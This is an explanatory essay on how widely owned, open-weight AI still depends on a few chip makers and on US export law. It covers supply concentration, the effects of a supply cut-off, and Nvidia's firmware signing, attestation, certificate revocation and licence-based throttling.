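# Chips and firmware as a common dependency of widely spread AI

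## Why can AI that many people own still depend on a few chip makers?

Advanced AI systems run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that training and using AI requires. The best known are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) of Nvidia, an American company that dominates the design of high-end AI chips and relies on TSMC of Taiwan to manufacture them. Very few companies can design or manufacture these chips, and the United States government controls where Nvidia may sell its most powerful products.

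AI models spread much more easily than chips. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and once a developer publishes that file, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. These open-weight models are one of the main routes to diffused AI, meaning AI systems that many separate people, firms and states own and direct. Some people in AI policy hope that diffusion will stop any one company or government from using AI to dominate everyone else. Its success depends partly on chips, because owners who have nothing else in common may still have the same supplier.

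### The case for spreading AI widely

In August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that as many people and businesses as possible should have AI agents that pursue their owners' goals and "check and compete with each other". People want different things, so he thinks any single superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability, would have to rank some people's values above others'. In his view, nobody could build one that is benevolent to everyone, so safety has to come from rivalry. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, Zuckerberg expects that courts would work better than they do now. Similarly, a lone owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had the same tool, people could use it to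 find and close security holes.

The idea appeared before the essay, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published by the machine-learning group fast.ai. It warned that restrictions on AI development would leave the strongest models to groups rich enough to train them or unscrupulous enough to steal them, and that these groups might become more powerful than any state. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes a milder version of the argument, listing among the benefits of open weights that more people get a real say in how AI develops and who governs it.

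In *Balance of terror*, published by Open Forum, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute objects to Zuckerberg's argument because criminals and hostile states would get the same tools, and because nobody knows whether a balance among 8.3 billion players would hold. Even if Zuckerberg can answer this serious objection, his argument still requires that agents obey their owners and that nobody can take away a large number of those agents at once.

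Zuckerberg recognizes that the balance depends on hardware. He worries that an AI able to improve itself might learn to get a hundred times more intelligence from each gigawatt, and so overtake everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power. His remedy is for Meta and other companies to build so much capacity that most of it can serve individuals' own goals. This addresses how much hardware there is, but not who supplies it. He touches on supply in a passage on American leadership, where he writes that export controls on silicon have slowed foreign AI laboratories and should continue. That position makes sense from Washington's point of view, since he wants the United States and its allies to lead, but it fits awkwardly with an argument about balance. To a country that buys its chips abroad, it is evidence that a government can hold back other people's AI by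 controlling their chips.

### Many owners, one supplier

Checks on power work best when they are independent of each other. Suppose that someone who wants to dominate has to defeat *n* AI systems separately, each with a different owner, and has a probability *p* of defeating any one of them. The chance of defeating them all is *pⁿ*. If *p* is 10%, that is one in a thousand with three owners, and each additional owner makes it ten times smaller. Now suppose that all the systems come from one supplier, and that someone has a probability *q* of stopping them all by acting through that supplier. The chance of losing every system becomes *q* + (1 − *q*)*pⁿ*. If *q* is 5%, this is about 5.1% with three owners and still 5% with three thousand. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a pattern engineers call common-cause failure. Beyond some point, extra copies add almost no protection because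 the remaining risk is one they all share.

A chip supplier has less control over its customers' AI than an owner does. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, an online essay, separates concentration in the development of AI, in the provision of AI services, and in the power to direct what those services do. A chip maker that cuts off a newspaper gains no power to direct the newspaper's AI, so its power is closer to a veto. A veto may be enough to undermine the diffusion argument, since an actor who can stop other people's systems and keep its own running doesn't need to direct theirs.

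A made-up example shows where the veto could come from. A hospital, a ministry and a newspaper are in a country that makes no advanced chips. The hospital runs an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on machines in its own basement, which *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* describes as possible for any institution with enough computing power. The ministry runs a different model, adapted to the national language, in a data centre that the national telephone company operates. The newspaper runs a third model on machines rented from a neocloud, a cloud company that specialises in renting out accelerators. The three models have different developers and operators, but all run on Nvidia accelerators.

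### From the model down to the factory

These owners have more control over the model than over any other layer. The hospital can retrain its copy, shrink it, strip out its safeguards or keep it unchanged for ten years, and DeepSeek cannot prevent this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which opposes open release for the most capable systems, notes that once a copy is downloaded, the developer can no longer monitor or limit its use, update its safeguards, revoke access or discontinue it. A government can forbid the hospital to use a model, but it cannot alter copies in other countries.

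The software framework sits below the model and turns it into a long series of mathematical operations. PyTorch, a widely used framework, is open source, so the hospital's engineers can read and modify it. The framework then passes the heavy arithmetic to libraries that Nvidia writes for its own chips, and the owner has less freedom at this layer. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford survey of what companies sell as sovereign AI, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) warn that a customer who built everything on Nvidia would have to rewrite a great deal of code to move to its rivals AMD or Intel.

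The driver is the software on the host computer that lets programs use the chip. Nvidia writes it and publishes new versions. The hospital chooses which version to install and when. The newspaper usually can't, because the neocloud maintains the machines. The neocloud can also end the newspaper's access, and a government with authority over the neocloud could order it to do so. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division have both promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe.

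Firmware is low-level software that runs on the chip itself, starts it up and manages it. Owning a chip does not give full control over its firmware. Nvidia signs its firmware with a signing key, a secret number that it alone holds, and the chip will not load firmware without a valid signature. This is meant to stop intruders from installing malicious firmware that would survive reinstalling all the software above it, but it also stops owners from installing their own. A hospital that owns the chip, for example, can choose only among the versions Nvidia has signed. As far as anyone has shown, the United States government has no signing key, but it does have legal authority over Nvidia.

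A chip's circuits are fixed once the factory has made them. An owner cannot remove a function the designers put in, even one that firmware leaves switched off, without physically attacking the hardware. Owners have even less control over the factory. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, trace the supply chain to a handful of firms, most of them in countries allied with the United States, including Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication, and ASML of the Netherlands in manufacturing equipment. The hospital has no influence over any of these companies, but several governments do.

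### Why owners overlook the dependency

Open models draw attention away from the chips and firmware they run on. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) found that companies often use the word "open" more as marketing than as a technical description. The later version of the paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, adds that claims of openness often leave out how concentrated the AI industry is. The newspaper's editor can truthfully say that no one can take the model away, but this covers only the model file, not the chips needed to run it.

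Governments can make the same mistake, because they tend to ask where the data is. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites empirical studies in which countries proved less autonomous than their data location and policies suggested, once the researchers considered ownership and supply chains. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) similarly criticises approaches based on data or software alone for assuming that hardware is unlimited and interchangeable. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities ask better questions about how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supplied the accelerators. The ministry does well on territory and ownership, but its accelerators come from companies in the same country as those that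 supplied the hospital and the newspaper.

Sellers also have a reason to blur the difference between owning AI infrastructure and being independent of its supplier. Meinhardt and colleagues found publicly announced Nvidia "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries by June 2026, often with a national telephone company as the local partner. They cite a report that sovereign AI brings in about $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue. A ministry that buys one of these data centres gets real benefits, such as keeping its citizens' records inside the country, but also becomes more reliant on Nvidia. The Stanford group judges that such offerings often rearrange dependence without removing it.

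SiPearl in France is designing European chips and Rapidus in Japan is building the capacity to manufacture advanced ones, but a domestic supply is a long way off for most countries. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, proposes a more modest goal of pooling enough computing capacity as a fallback to make dependence reversible. Without that fallback, it argues, whoever controls the accelerators can ignore a country's rules when they matter most.

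### Four levers, and which of them exist

People who discuss control over AI chips tend to conflate several powers that differ considerably in how real they are and how quickly they would cause harm.

Refusing new chips means that a maker declines to sell them or a government forbids the sale. Governments already do this. Kazakhstan waited through long delays for its first supercomputer because of American export controls on Nvidia chips, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Smuggling weakens such controls, and O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence of large-scale diversion of AI chips to countries subject to them. Refusal also doesn't affect the installed base, the accelerators already in use. If sales to their country stopped tomorrow, the hospital, the ministry and the newspaper would keep running as usual until they wanted to expand or their machines wore out.

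A chip maker can also affect chips that customers already have by withholding drivers, firmware, repairs or technical help. This requires no new technology, because a company that alone writes and signs the software can stop providing it. The effect would be gradual. The hospital's model would keep working, but newly discovered security flaws would stay unfixed, and eventually new versions of the framework would require a driver that the hospital could not get.

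Observing means knowing where chips are and who has them. Some of this knowledge already exists. Chip makers have sales records, neoclouds know their tenants, and Nvidia offers monitoring software that it says runs with the user's knowledge and consent. A check that reports a chip's location to a regulator, even if the owner would not have volunteered it, would go further. O'Gara and colleagues discuss such a check as something engineers could build, though tampering and privacy remain open problems. They also note that chip makers have a commercial motive to watch more closely, since customers have bought gaming GPUs in bulk and used them to train AI in breach of Nvidia's terms.

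Disabling or slowing chips remotely would do the most damage to diffused AI, because it could affect the chips already in use all at once. The newspaper's neocloud can already shut off its machines at any time. A similar control could be built for the hospital's own chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would perform operations only while they hold a valid licence, and suggest that smuggled chips in countries under export controls could be deactivated. Such a design would have to withstand physical attacks by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states. O'Gara and colleagues say that robust protection against tampering still needs research.

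It has only been alleged that chips already on the market contain a secret means of disabling them. That allegation was behind China's 2025 dispute with Nvidia over the H20 chip. Nvidia flatly denied it in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, and argued that such a function would be a gift to hackers. Nvidia's GPUs are also used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so a means of disabling them would put those systems at risk as well as AI.

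The denial concerns what is in the chips, and Nvidia still holds the signing key. Holding the key is different from having a kill switch, and nothing in the public record shows otherwise, but any firmware update that added a disabling function would need Nvidia's signature. The hospital could decline to install such an update, but it would then go without any security fixes in the same release.

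## How concentrated is the supply of AI chips, and what does a supply cut-off do?

A refusal to sell chips hurts a buyer only if nobody else will sell them. The effect of a cut-off therefore depends on how many suppliers there are and which governments have authority over them. Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so the best public figures are estimates. Most come from the research organisation Epoch AI, especially its *AI Chip Sales* database, which is built from company earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage. The true number could be higher or lower than a typical entry by a factor of about 1.5, though the Nvidia figures are the most reliable.

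### From design to finished chip

Five companies design most of the world's accelerators. They had shipped roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips but over 66% of the computing capacity in use. To add up chips of different power, Epoch AI converts them into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a data-centre GPU from 2022) that could do the same number of simple operations per second.

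| Designer | H100 equivalents shipped, Q4 2025 | Share of the five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

Google has gained ground since then. Broadcom, which supplies Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is 2 million H100 equivalents, double the previous quarter's total. Epoch AI (2026) expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, an average of nearly 6 million a quarter.

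In the AI chip market, a company's share of the installed base soon catches up with its share of sales. The world's stock of AI computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year that Epoch AI measured. At that pace, chips less than a year old make up about 62% of the total, and chips less than two years old about 85%. If that growth continued and chip makers built a function into every new chip from a certain date, most of the world's AI computing power would have that function about a year later.

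Manufacturing is more concentrated than design. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to TSMC, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia to AMD still depends on TSMC's factories. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, though it is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany. It also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. Almost all of that memory, a fast, stacked type called high-bandwidth memory, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

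Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Many of the best-known AI developers own very little computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* finds that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. These developers can lose their computing power as soon as a provider ends the contract, even if chip sales continue.

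### How far American export law reaches

Four of the five designers in the table are American, and together they shipped 97% of the computing power it lists. The United States can regulate these companies directly, but the chips they sell abroad need not pass through U.S. territory. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, contractors there and elsewhere assemble them into servers, and a server may go straight from Asia to a customer in the Gulf.

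Under the foreign direct product rule, American export controls can cover an item made abroad if the maker produced it directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. That test alone would cover a very large part of the world's electronics, so the rule adds a second condition about the item's destination or the parties to the deal. The rule has several versions, each with its own list of technologies and of destinations or companies.

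Suppose Huawei designs a chip in Shenzhen and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan. No American company takes part in the sale, and nothing crosses an American border. But TSMC's factories rely on machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and Huawei is on one of the lists, so TSMC would need an American licence. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders after Washington extended the rule in this way in 2020. If it broke the rule, it could lose access to the American machines and software that keep its factories running.

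In 2022 the Commerce Department wrote a version of the rule for advanced AI chips. In December 2024 it extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, including memory that SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea. ASML's case is somewhat different because the Dutch government licenses its exports and has never let its most advanced machines go to China. Washington relies partly on persuading the Dutch, although it also has some legal authority over machines that contain American parts.

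The Commerce Department even claims some authority over the main alternative. In May 2025 it warned companies around the world that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators could break American export law, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with controlled American technology. The warning is unlikely to stop anyone in China from using Ascend chips, but it might deter a bank in Dubai that has an office in New York.

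So the number of suppliers depends on what a buyer is worried about. If the worry is a decision by Nvidia's management, the buyer has several alternatives, and they are improving. A decision by the American government could cover almost all of them at once. In the earlier example, *q* is the chance that someone defeats every AI system through a shared supplier. Buying from AMD as well as Nvidia lowers *q* if the danger is a company but hardly changes it if the danger is a state.

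### CUDA and the cost of switching

A buyer who finds another chip still has to make existing software work on it. The main obstacle is CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. It consists of a way to write programs for Nvidia's chips, tools to compile and debug them, and libraries of routines, tuned by Nvidia over many years, that do PyTorch's heavy arithmetic. For each routine a program uses, another maker's chip needs one that gives the same result at a similar speed. If that routine is missing or too slow, somebody has to write or improve it, and a large AI system may depend on hundreds of routines.

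This kind of lock-in reinforces itself. Researchers write for Nvidia's chips because others do, so new methods appear there first. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), by a technology investor, counts mentions of chips in research papers and finds Nvidia still far ahead. Mentions of AMD's chips rose from 251 to 472 in a year and those of Huawei's Ascend 910 from 137 to 213, but Apple's computers had more than either, with 998. The index measures researchers' habits and misses most of what large companies do. For example, mentions of TPUs fell 7% while Google was shipping far more of them.

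Large buyers can switch away from Nvidia more easily, because the cost of rewriting software is roughly fixed. A company that spends billions on chips can hire a few hundred engineers to save a fraction of the bill. A hospital cannot, but it also needs less software, because running a finished open-weight model takes far fewer routines than developing a new one. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, supports AMD chips and TPUs as well as Nvidia's. CUDA probably makes switching harder for a university laboratory that writes unusual code than for a ministry that runs a standard model.

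### TPUs and Huawei's Ascend as substitutes

Google's TPUs are already a substitute for Nvidia's chips at the top of the market. For years outsiders could only rent them, but Google then began to sell them, and SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* reports that Anthropic alone wanted at least a million. One chip of that generation does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says the next one matches or beats Nvidia's newest, the Vera Rubin, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Tan sells the chip, so his comparison needs independent tests, but customers are committing large sums. Broadcom and two finance companies plan more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. TPUs don't help a country that fears a US cut-off, because an American company designs them and TSMC makes them.

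Huawei's Ascend line is the only large alternative from outside the American system, and Huawei doesn't make nearly enough of these chips to replace American ones. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so Huawei's total computing power would be 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, it would be only 6%. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia started shipping in 2022. Its actual performance is probably even lower, because CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, is much less mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs.

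The gap between Nvidia and Huawei narrows when price is included. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. On those assumptions, Nvidia's chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips move the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar. Memory speed often limits how fast a model writes out an answer, so a buyer who only wants to run models might find Huawei's chip acceptable.

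That buyer might not be able to get any of Huawei's chips. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving some 18% for everyone else. If the rest of the world took 18% of Nvidia's output in 2026, it would receive a little over 4 million H100 equivalents, nearly five times everything Huawei will make. Chinese companies want Huawei's chips too. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue this year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders it already holds.

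Huawei has also relied on the supply chain it is supposed to replace. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and Epoch AI says that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled such parts. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, using Huawei chips delayed the training of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's next model, and DeepSeek still ran most of its service on Western hardware. A country that managed to switch to Huawei would depend on a company under Beijing's authority.

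### What happens to a country that cannot buy more

Suppose a country owns 10% of the world's AI computing power when its suppliers stop selling to it, and other buyers take the chips it would have bought. Suppose also that the world's stock triples each year, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates it did in 2025. If the country starts with 10 units out of 100, it still has 10 a year later, but the world has 300, so its share is 3.3%. After two years the world has 900 and the country's share is 1.1%, even though all its chips still work as well as they did on the first day.

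If a country's stock is frozen when it holds a share *s* of the world's total, its share after *t* years is *s*/*gᵗ*, where *g* is the factor by which the world's stock grows each year. The latest measured value of *g* is 2.6, so a 10% share falls to 3.8% after one year and 1.5% after two. Epoch AI has also measured the computing power added each quarter, which has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The two figures are consistent, because a stock grows at roughly the same rate as its additions once that rate has held for a while.

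Chips also wear out, or become too expensive to run compared with newer ones. Nobody seems to have measured how fast this happens. Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its totals, noting that experts disagree about how long the hardware lasts and that the effect on a fast-growing total is probably small. An invented retirement rate of 20% a year, equivalent to an average life of five years, shows what difference retirements could make. In the first year the world loses 20 of its 100 units and adds 160, ending with 240, while the frozen country falls from 10 to 8. In the second year the world loses 48 and adds 416, ending with 608, while the country falls to 6.4.

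| Assumption | Start | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World stock triples each year, no retirement | 10% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| World stock grows 2.6 times, no retirement | 10% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| The same growth, 20% of chips retire each year | 10% | 3.3% | 1.1% |

The slower growth and the retirements happen to nearly cancel out, so the last row matches the first. At a retirement rate of 10%, the shares would be 3.6% and 1.3%. Retirements affect the country's absolute capacity much more than its share. With no retirements, capacity is unchanged after two years, while at a 20% rate it falls by more than a third.

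Measuring only raw arithmetic capacity may understate the damage. Epoch AI also tracks the world's chip capacity for running AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. That capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 in the latest year. If it kept growing at that pace, the country's share of it would be 2.2% after one year and 0.5% after two. The country can get more out of its old chips by downloading improved open-weight models, but everyone else can do the same, so its relative position doesn't improve.

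Whether a shrinking share matters depends on what the AI is for. The hospital in the earlier example needs its model to read scans, which don't get harder when others buy more chips. The ministry may need to defend its networks against attackers whose computing power has grown nearly sevenfold while its own has stayed the same. The case for spreading AI widely rests on owners being able to check one another. That depends on their relative strength, which a cut-off erodes within a year or two, mainly because everyone else is buying chips so fast. If the world's stock grew only 1.5 times a year, the country would still have 4.4% of it after two years.

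Cut-offs are also incomplete in practice. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, and that the middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. Trade records show signs of this smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Renting chips is another way around a cut-off. According to Epoch AI, American controls as of April 2026 generally allowed Chinese customers to use chips in data centres outside China, although a November 2026 rule has since addressed remote access. A country that rents chips instead of buying them keeps its share of computing power for now, but the chips' owner can cut off its access much faster than a seller could.

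### Bans and conditional approvals

The clearest recent example of a cut-off is the American ban on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China to stay within earlier export limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. Nvidia was left with chips and supply contracts that it had little other use for, and took a charge of about $4.5 billion. In July the company said that officials had promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

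China could bargain because it had restricted shipments of rare earths and magnets, which American industry needs. SemiAnalysis reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the return of Nvidia's sales as necessary to restart those shipments. Washington had imposed the ban almost overnight and dropped it within about three months. Chinese companies kept using the H20s they already had during the ban, and when sales became possible again, Beijing discouraged them from buying more. Few other countries could have responded as China did, and a government with no rare earths and no Huawei to fall back on would have had to wait for Washington to change its mind.

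The loosening went further in December 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, opposed the move, arguing that the controls are still effective because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. Shipments then stalled in 2026 while companies waited for regulators, Tom's Hardware reports. The uncertainty itself harms buyers, because a Chinese cloud company planning a data centre two years ahead cannot know which Nvidia chips, if any, it will be allowed to buy.

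The United States has influenced the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia mostly by granting or withholding permission to buy chips. In 2023 it extended its export controls to more countries, including these two, as the researcher Lennart Heim explains in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. One worry was that Chinese companies could use chips in the Gulf remotely. The controls had an effect before any large shipment arrived. In December 2023 the chief executive of G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, said it was phasing out Chinese hardware to reassure its American partners.

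In May 2025 the two governments announced a plan for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Lutnick said that American companies would operate its data centres and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. That November the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, on condition that both meet strict security and reporting requirements. Despite their wealth and strong ties to Washington, the Gulf states accepted terms on whose equipment they use, who runs the data centres and what they report, so smaller buyers can expect to have less say.

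Scarcity strengthens the American position because a seller that refuses one customer can sell the same chips to another and lose little. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in May that the shortage of AI chips gives the United States more leverage and more reason to be selective about where each chip goes. If supply caught up with demand, Nvidia would lose more from each refused sale and would presumably lobby harder against refusals.

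Conditions on chip exports are only useful if Washington can tell whether buyers are meeting them. It currently relies heavily on paperwork, inspections and buyers' desire for further shipments. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is expected to include in the annual defence bill, would add checks on where exported chips are after delivery.

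## What can a chip maker already do through firmware, drivers and licences?

A chip maker keeps some control over an accelerator after selling it, because the owner cannot use the chip without the maker's software. Nvidia is the best case to study because its chips provide most of the world's AI computing power and it publishes a lot of documentation about the software that runs them.

### How an Nvidia chip starts up

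When the hospital from the earlier example switches on its server, several programs start on the GPU one after another, and each checks the next before running it. This process applies to Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and its successor Blackwell, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.

1. A small security processor inside the GPU starts as soon as it has power, without waiting for the server's main processor. Its first code sits in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite once the factory has made the chip. Engineers call this the root of trust, because every later check relies on it.
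2. The driver on the server waits until the security processor is ready. It then sends a message with the location of a small firmware program and that program's signature.
3. The security processor checks the signature and, if it is valid, runs the program.
4. That program checks Nvidia's main firmware and starts it on the GPU System Processor, a management processor on the same chip.
5. The driver receives a message of success or an error. After a success, the driver and the main firmware manage the chip together.

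The signature check uses standard public-key cryptography. Nvidia computes a hash of the firmware, a 384-bit fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. It then turns the hash *h* into a signature *s* = *hᵈ* mod *N*, where *d* is the secret signing key and "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. The chip computes *sᵉ* mod *N* from the public numbers *N* and *e*, and gets *h* back only if the signer knew *d*. Real systems also pad the hash before signing it. *N* is about 3,072 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to work out *d* from it.

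The driver's message also contains the public key, but an owner can't get modified firmware to run by signing it with their own key and sending that key instead. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper, that the check relies on a key fused into the chip, and only firmware that Nvidia has signed will run. The hardware also prevents anyone from changing the firmware between resets.

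The security processor also handles settings that change how the chip behaves without new firmware. The Linux kernel documentation gives examples such as sharing the chip among virtual machines, correcting memory errors and connecting to other GPUs. None of these settings disables the chip, but if a maker had already put a restriction into its firmware, it might only need to change a setting to turn the restriction on.

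### Which parts are open and which are closed

Nvidia publishes the source code of part of the driver, but not of the software that runs on the chip itself.

| Part | Where it runs | Public source code? | Who can change it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First start-up code | Chip | No | Nobody after manufacture |
| Main firmware | Chip | No | Nvidia |
| Driver's kernel modules | Server | Yes | Anyone |
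| CUDA and the rest of the driver | Server | Mostly no | Nvidia |

The kernel modules are the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system and communicates with the GPU. Nvidia releases their source code with every driver version, under licences that let anyone modify and share it. Blackwell and later chips work only with these open modules. The hospital's engineers could check the code for anything suspicious and install modules they had built from it, provided the version matched the rest of the driver.

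They could not do the same with the main firmware. Nvidia releases it only as binary files, which contain machine code without the readable source. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* describes a single batch of 62MB. According to Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*, the management processor also does work that the driver traditionally did on the server, which can make the chip faster. The hospital can read the instructions that go to the chip, but not all of the code that carries them out.

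The libraries that programs such as PyTorch use to reach the chip, including CUDA, are also largely closed. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, the company recommends using the open kernel modules with these proprietary components. Independent drivers don't remove the dependency either. Nouveau, an open-source driver, can use Nvidia's firmware to control the chip's clock speed and temperature, but Nvidia's closed software does not run on it.

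### What attestation shows

The newspaper rents its GPUs, so it cannot directly check whether they are genuine or whether someone has tampered with their firmware. Attestation gives it evidence from the chip. In the version Nvidia documents, software on the rented server sends the GPU a random number. The chip measures its firmware, its hardware configuration and its state at start-up and while running. It signs the measurements and the random number with a key unique to that chip. The number is new each time, so a dishonest operator cannot reuse an old report from a healthy machine.

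A chain of certificates links the chip's key to Nvidia's root certificate. The server sends the report and the certificates to Nvidia's cloud-based Remote Attestation Service. The service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia generates for each new version of the driver or of the firmware stored on the card. It then issues a signed token with the result, which the newspaper can check.

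If the GPU passes attestation, the newspaper knows that the chip is genuine and runs a version Nvidia released, but not whether that version is harmless. If Nvidia put a hidden disabling function into an official release, the reference values would include it, and every chip with that function would pass. Attestation is more useful against outsiders. If a thief stole Nvidia's signing key and used it to sign modified firmware, the chip would run the firmware, but the measurements should not match any reference value unless the thief could forge those too.

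An owner can also run the check with a local program instead of Nvidia's service. According to a wiki of the IETF, a body that develops internet standards, Nvidia lets anyone download the reference values. Intel runs a verification service that works alongside Nvidia's, and Alibaba Cloud in China tells its customers to compare the measurements with the chip vendor's values. All these routes depend on Nvidia's statement of what its firmware should look like. The reference files also give the measurements generic, numbered names, so an outsider may struggle to tell which component caused a mismatch.

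### What Nvidia gains if customers insist on a pass

Attestation gives Nvidia more power when customers refuse to use chips that fail it. Nvidia can revoke the certificate of a single GPU or of a driver or firmware version, and later checks will then fail. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the owner of a GPU with a revoked certificate stop using it and get a replacement. The guide describes a revoked driver or firmware version as "no longer usable" and tells the owner to switch to another one. Nvidia can have good reasons to revoke a certificate, such as a serious security flaw in a driver or someone extracting a chip's secret key to imitate that chip.

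A chip can still do arithmetic after revocation, and the other effects depend on how the customer has set up the system. Revocation matters most in confidential computing, which encrypts data even while a machine is processing it, so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that in this mode CUDA programs may run only after attestation succeeds. A company can also configure its systems to release passwords and encrypted software only to machines that pass attestation, according to Nvidia's documentation for such systems.

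Suppose a neocloud has 10,000 GPUs, all on the same driver version, and rents 6,000 of them to customers who insist on attestation. If Nvidia revoked that version, the neocloud would have to update those 6,000 GPUs or lose the customers, even though every chip still worked. Nvidia would not need access to any of the machines to do this. The hospital has no such customers, so it could ignore the revocation if it didn't use confidential computing.

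Nvidia's power over chip owners grows as attestation becomes a normal condition of doing business. Banks, insurers and governments might each require it for sensible reasons, without meaning to give Nvidia a say over which firmware versions their suppliers can run. Confidential computing also protects secrecy better than it protects access. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude denial-of-service attacks, which aim to make a system unavailable, from the threats it covers.

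Through the service, Nvidia also collects the internet address and unique identity of each GPU checked. The company says it needs this information to run the service, keep it secure and fix problems.

### When a paid licence lapses

Nvidia already sells software that stops working properly without a valid licence. Its virtual GPU software lets several virtual machines, which are simulated computers on one server, share a physical GPU. Each virtual machine requests a licence over the network when it starts and returns it for others to use when it shuts down.

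According to Nvidia's *Licensing*, in the version for AI and other computing work, a virtual machine that never obtains a licence runs at full speed for 20 minutes. Its computing performance then drops to an idle level. A machine that had a licence but lost contact with the licence server has seven days by default before its performance drops. Full performance returns as soon as the machine has a valid licence. Customers who run their own licence server, instead of using the one Nvidia runs in the cloud, can change the seven-day period.

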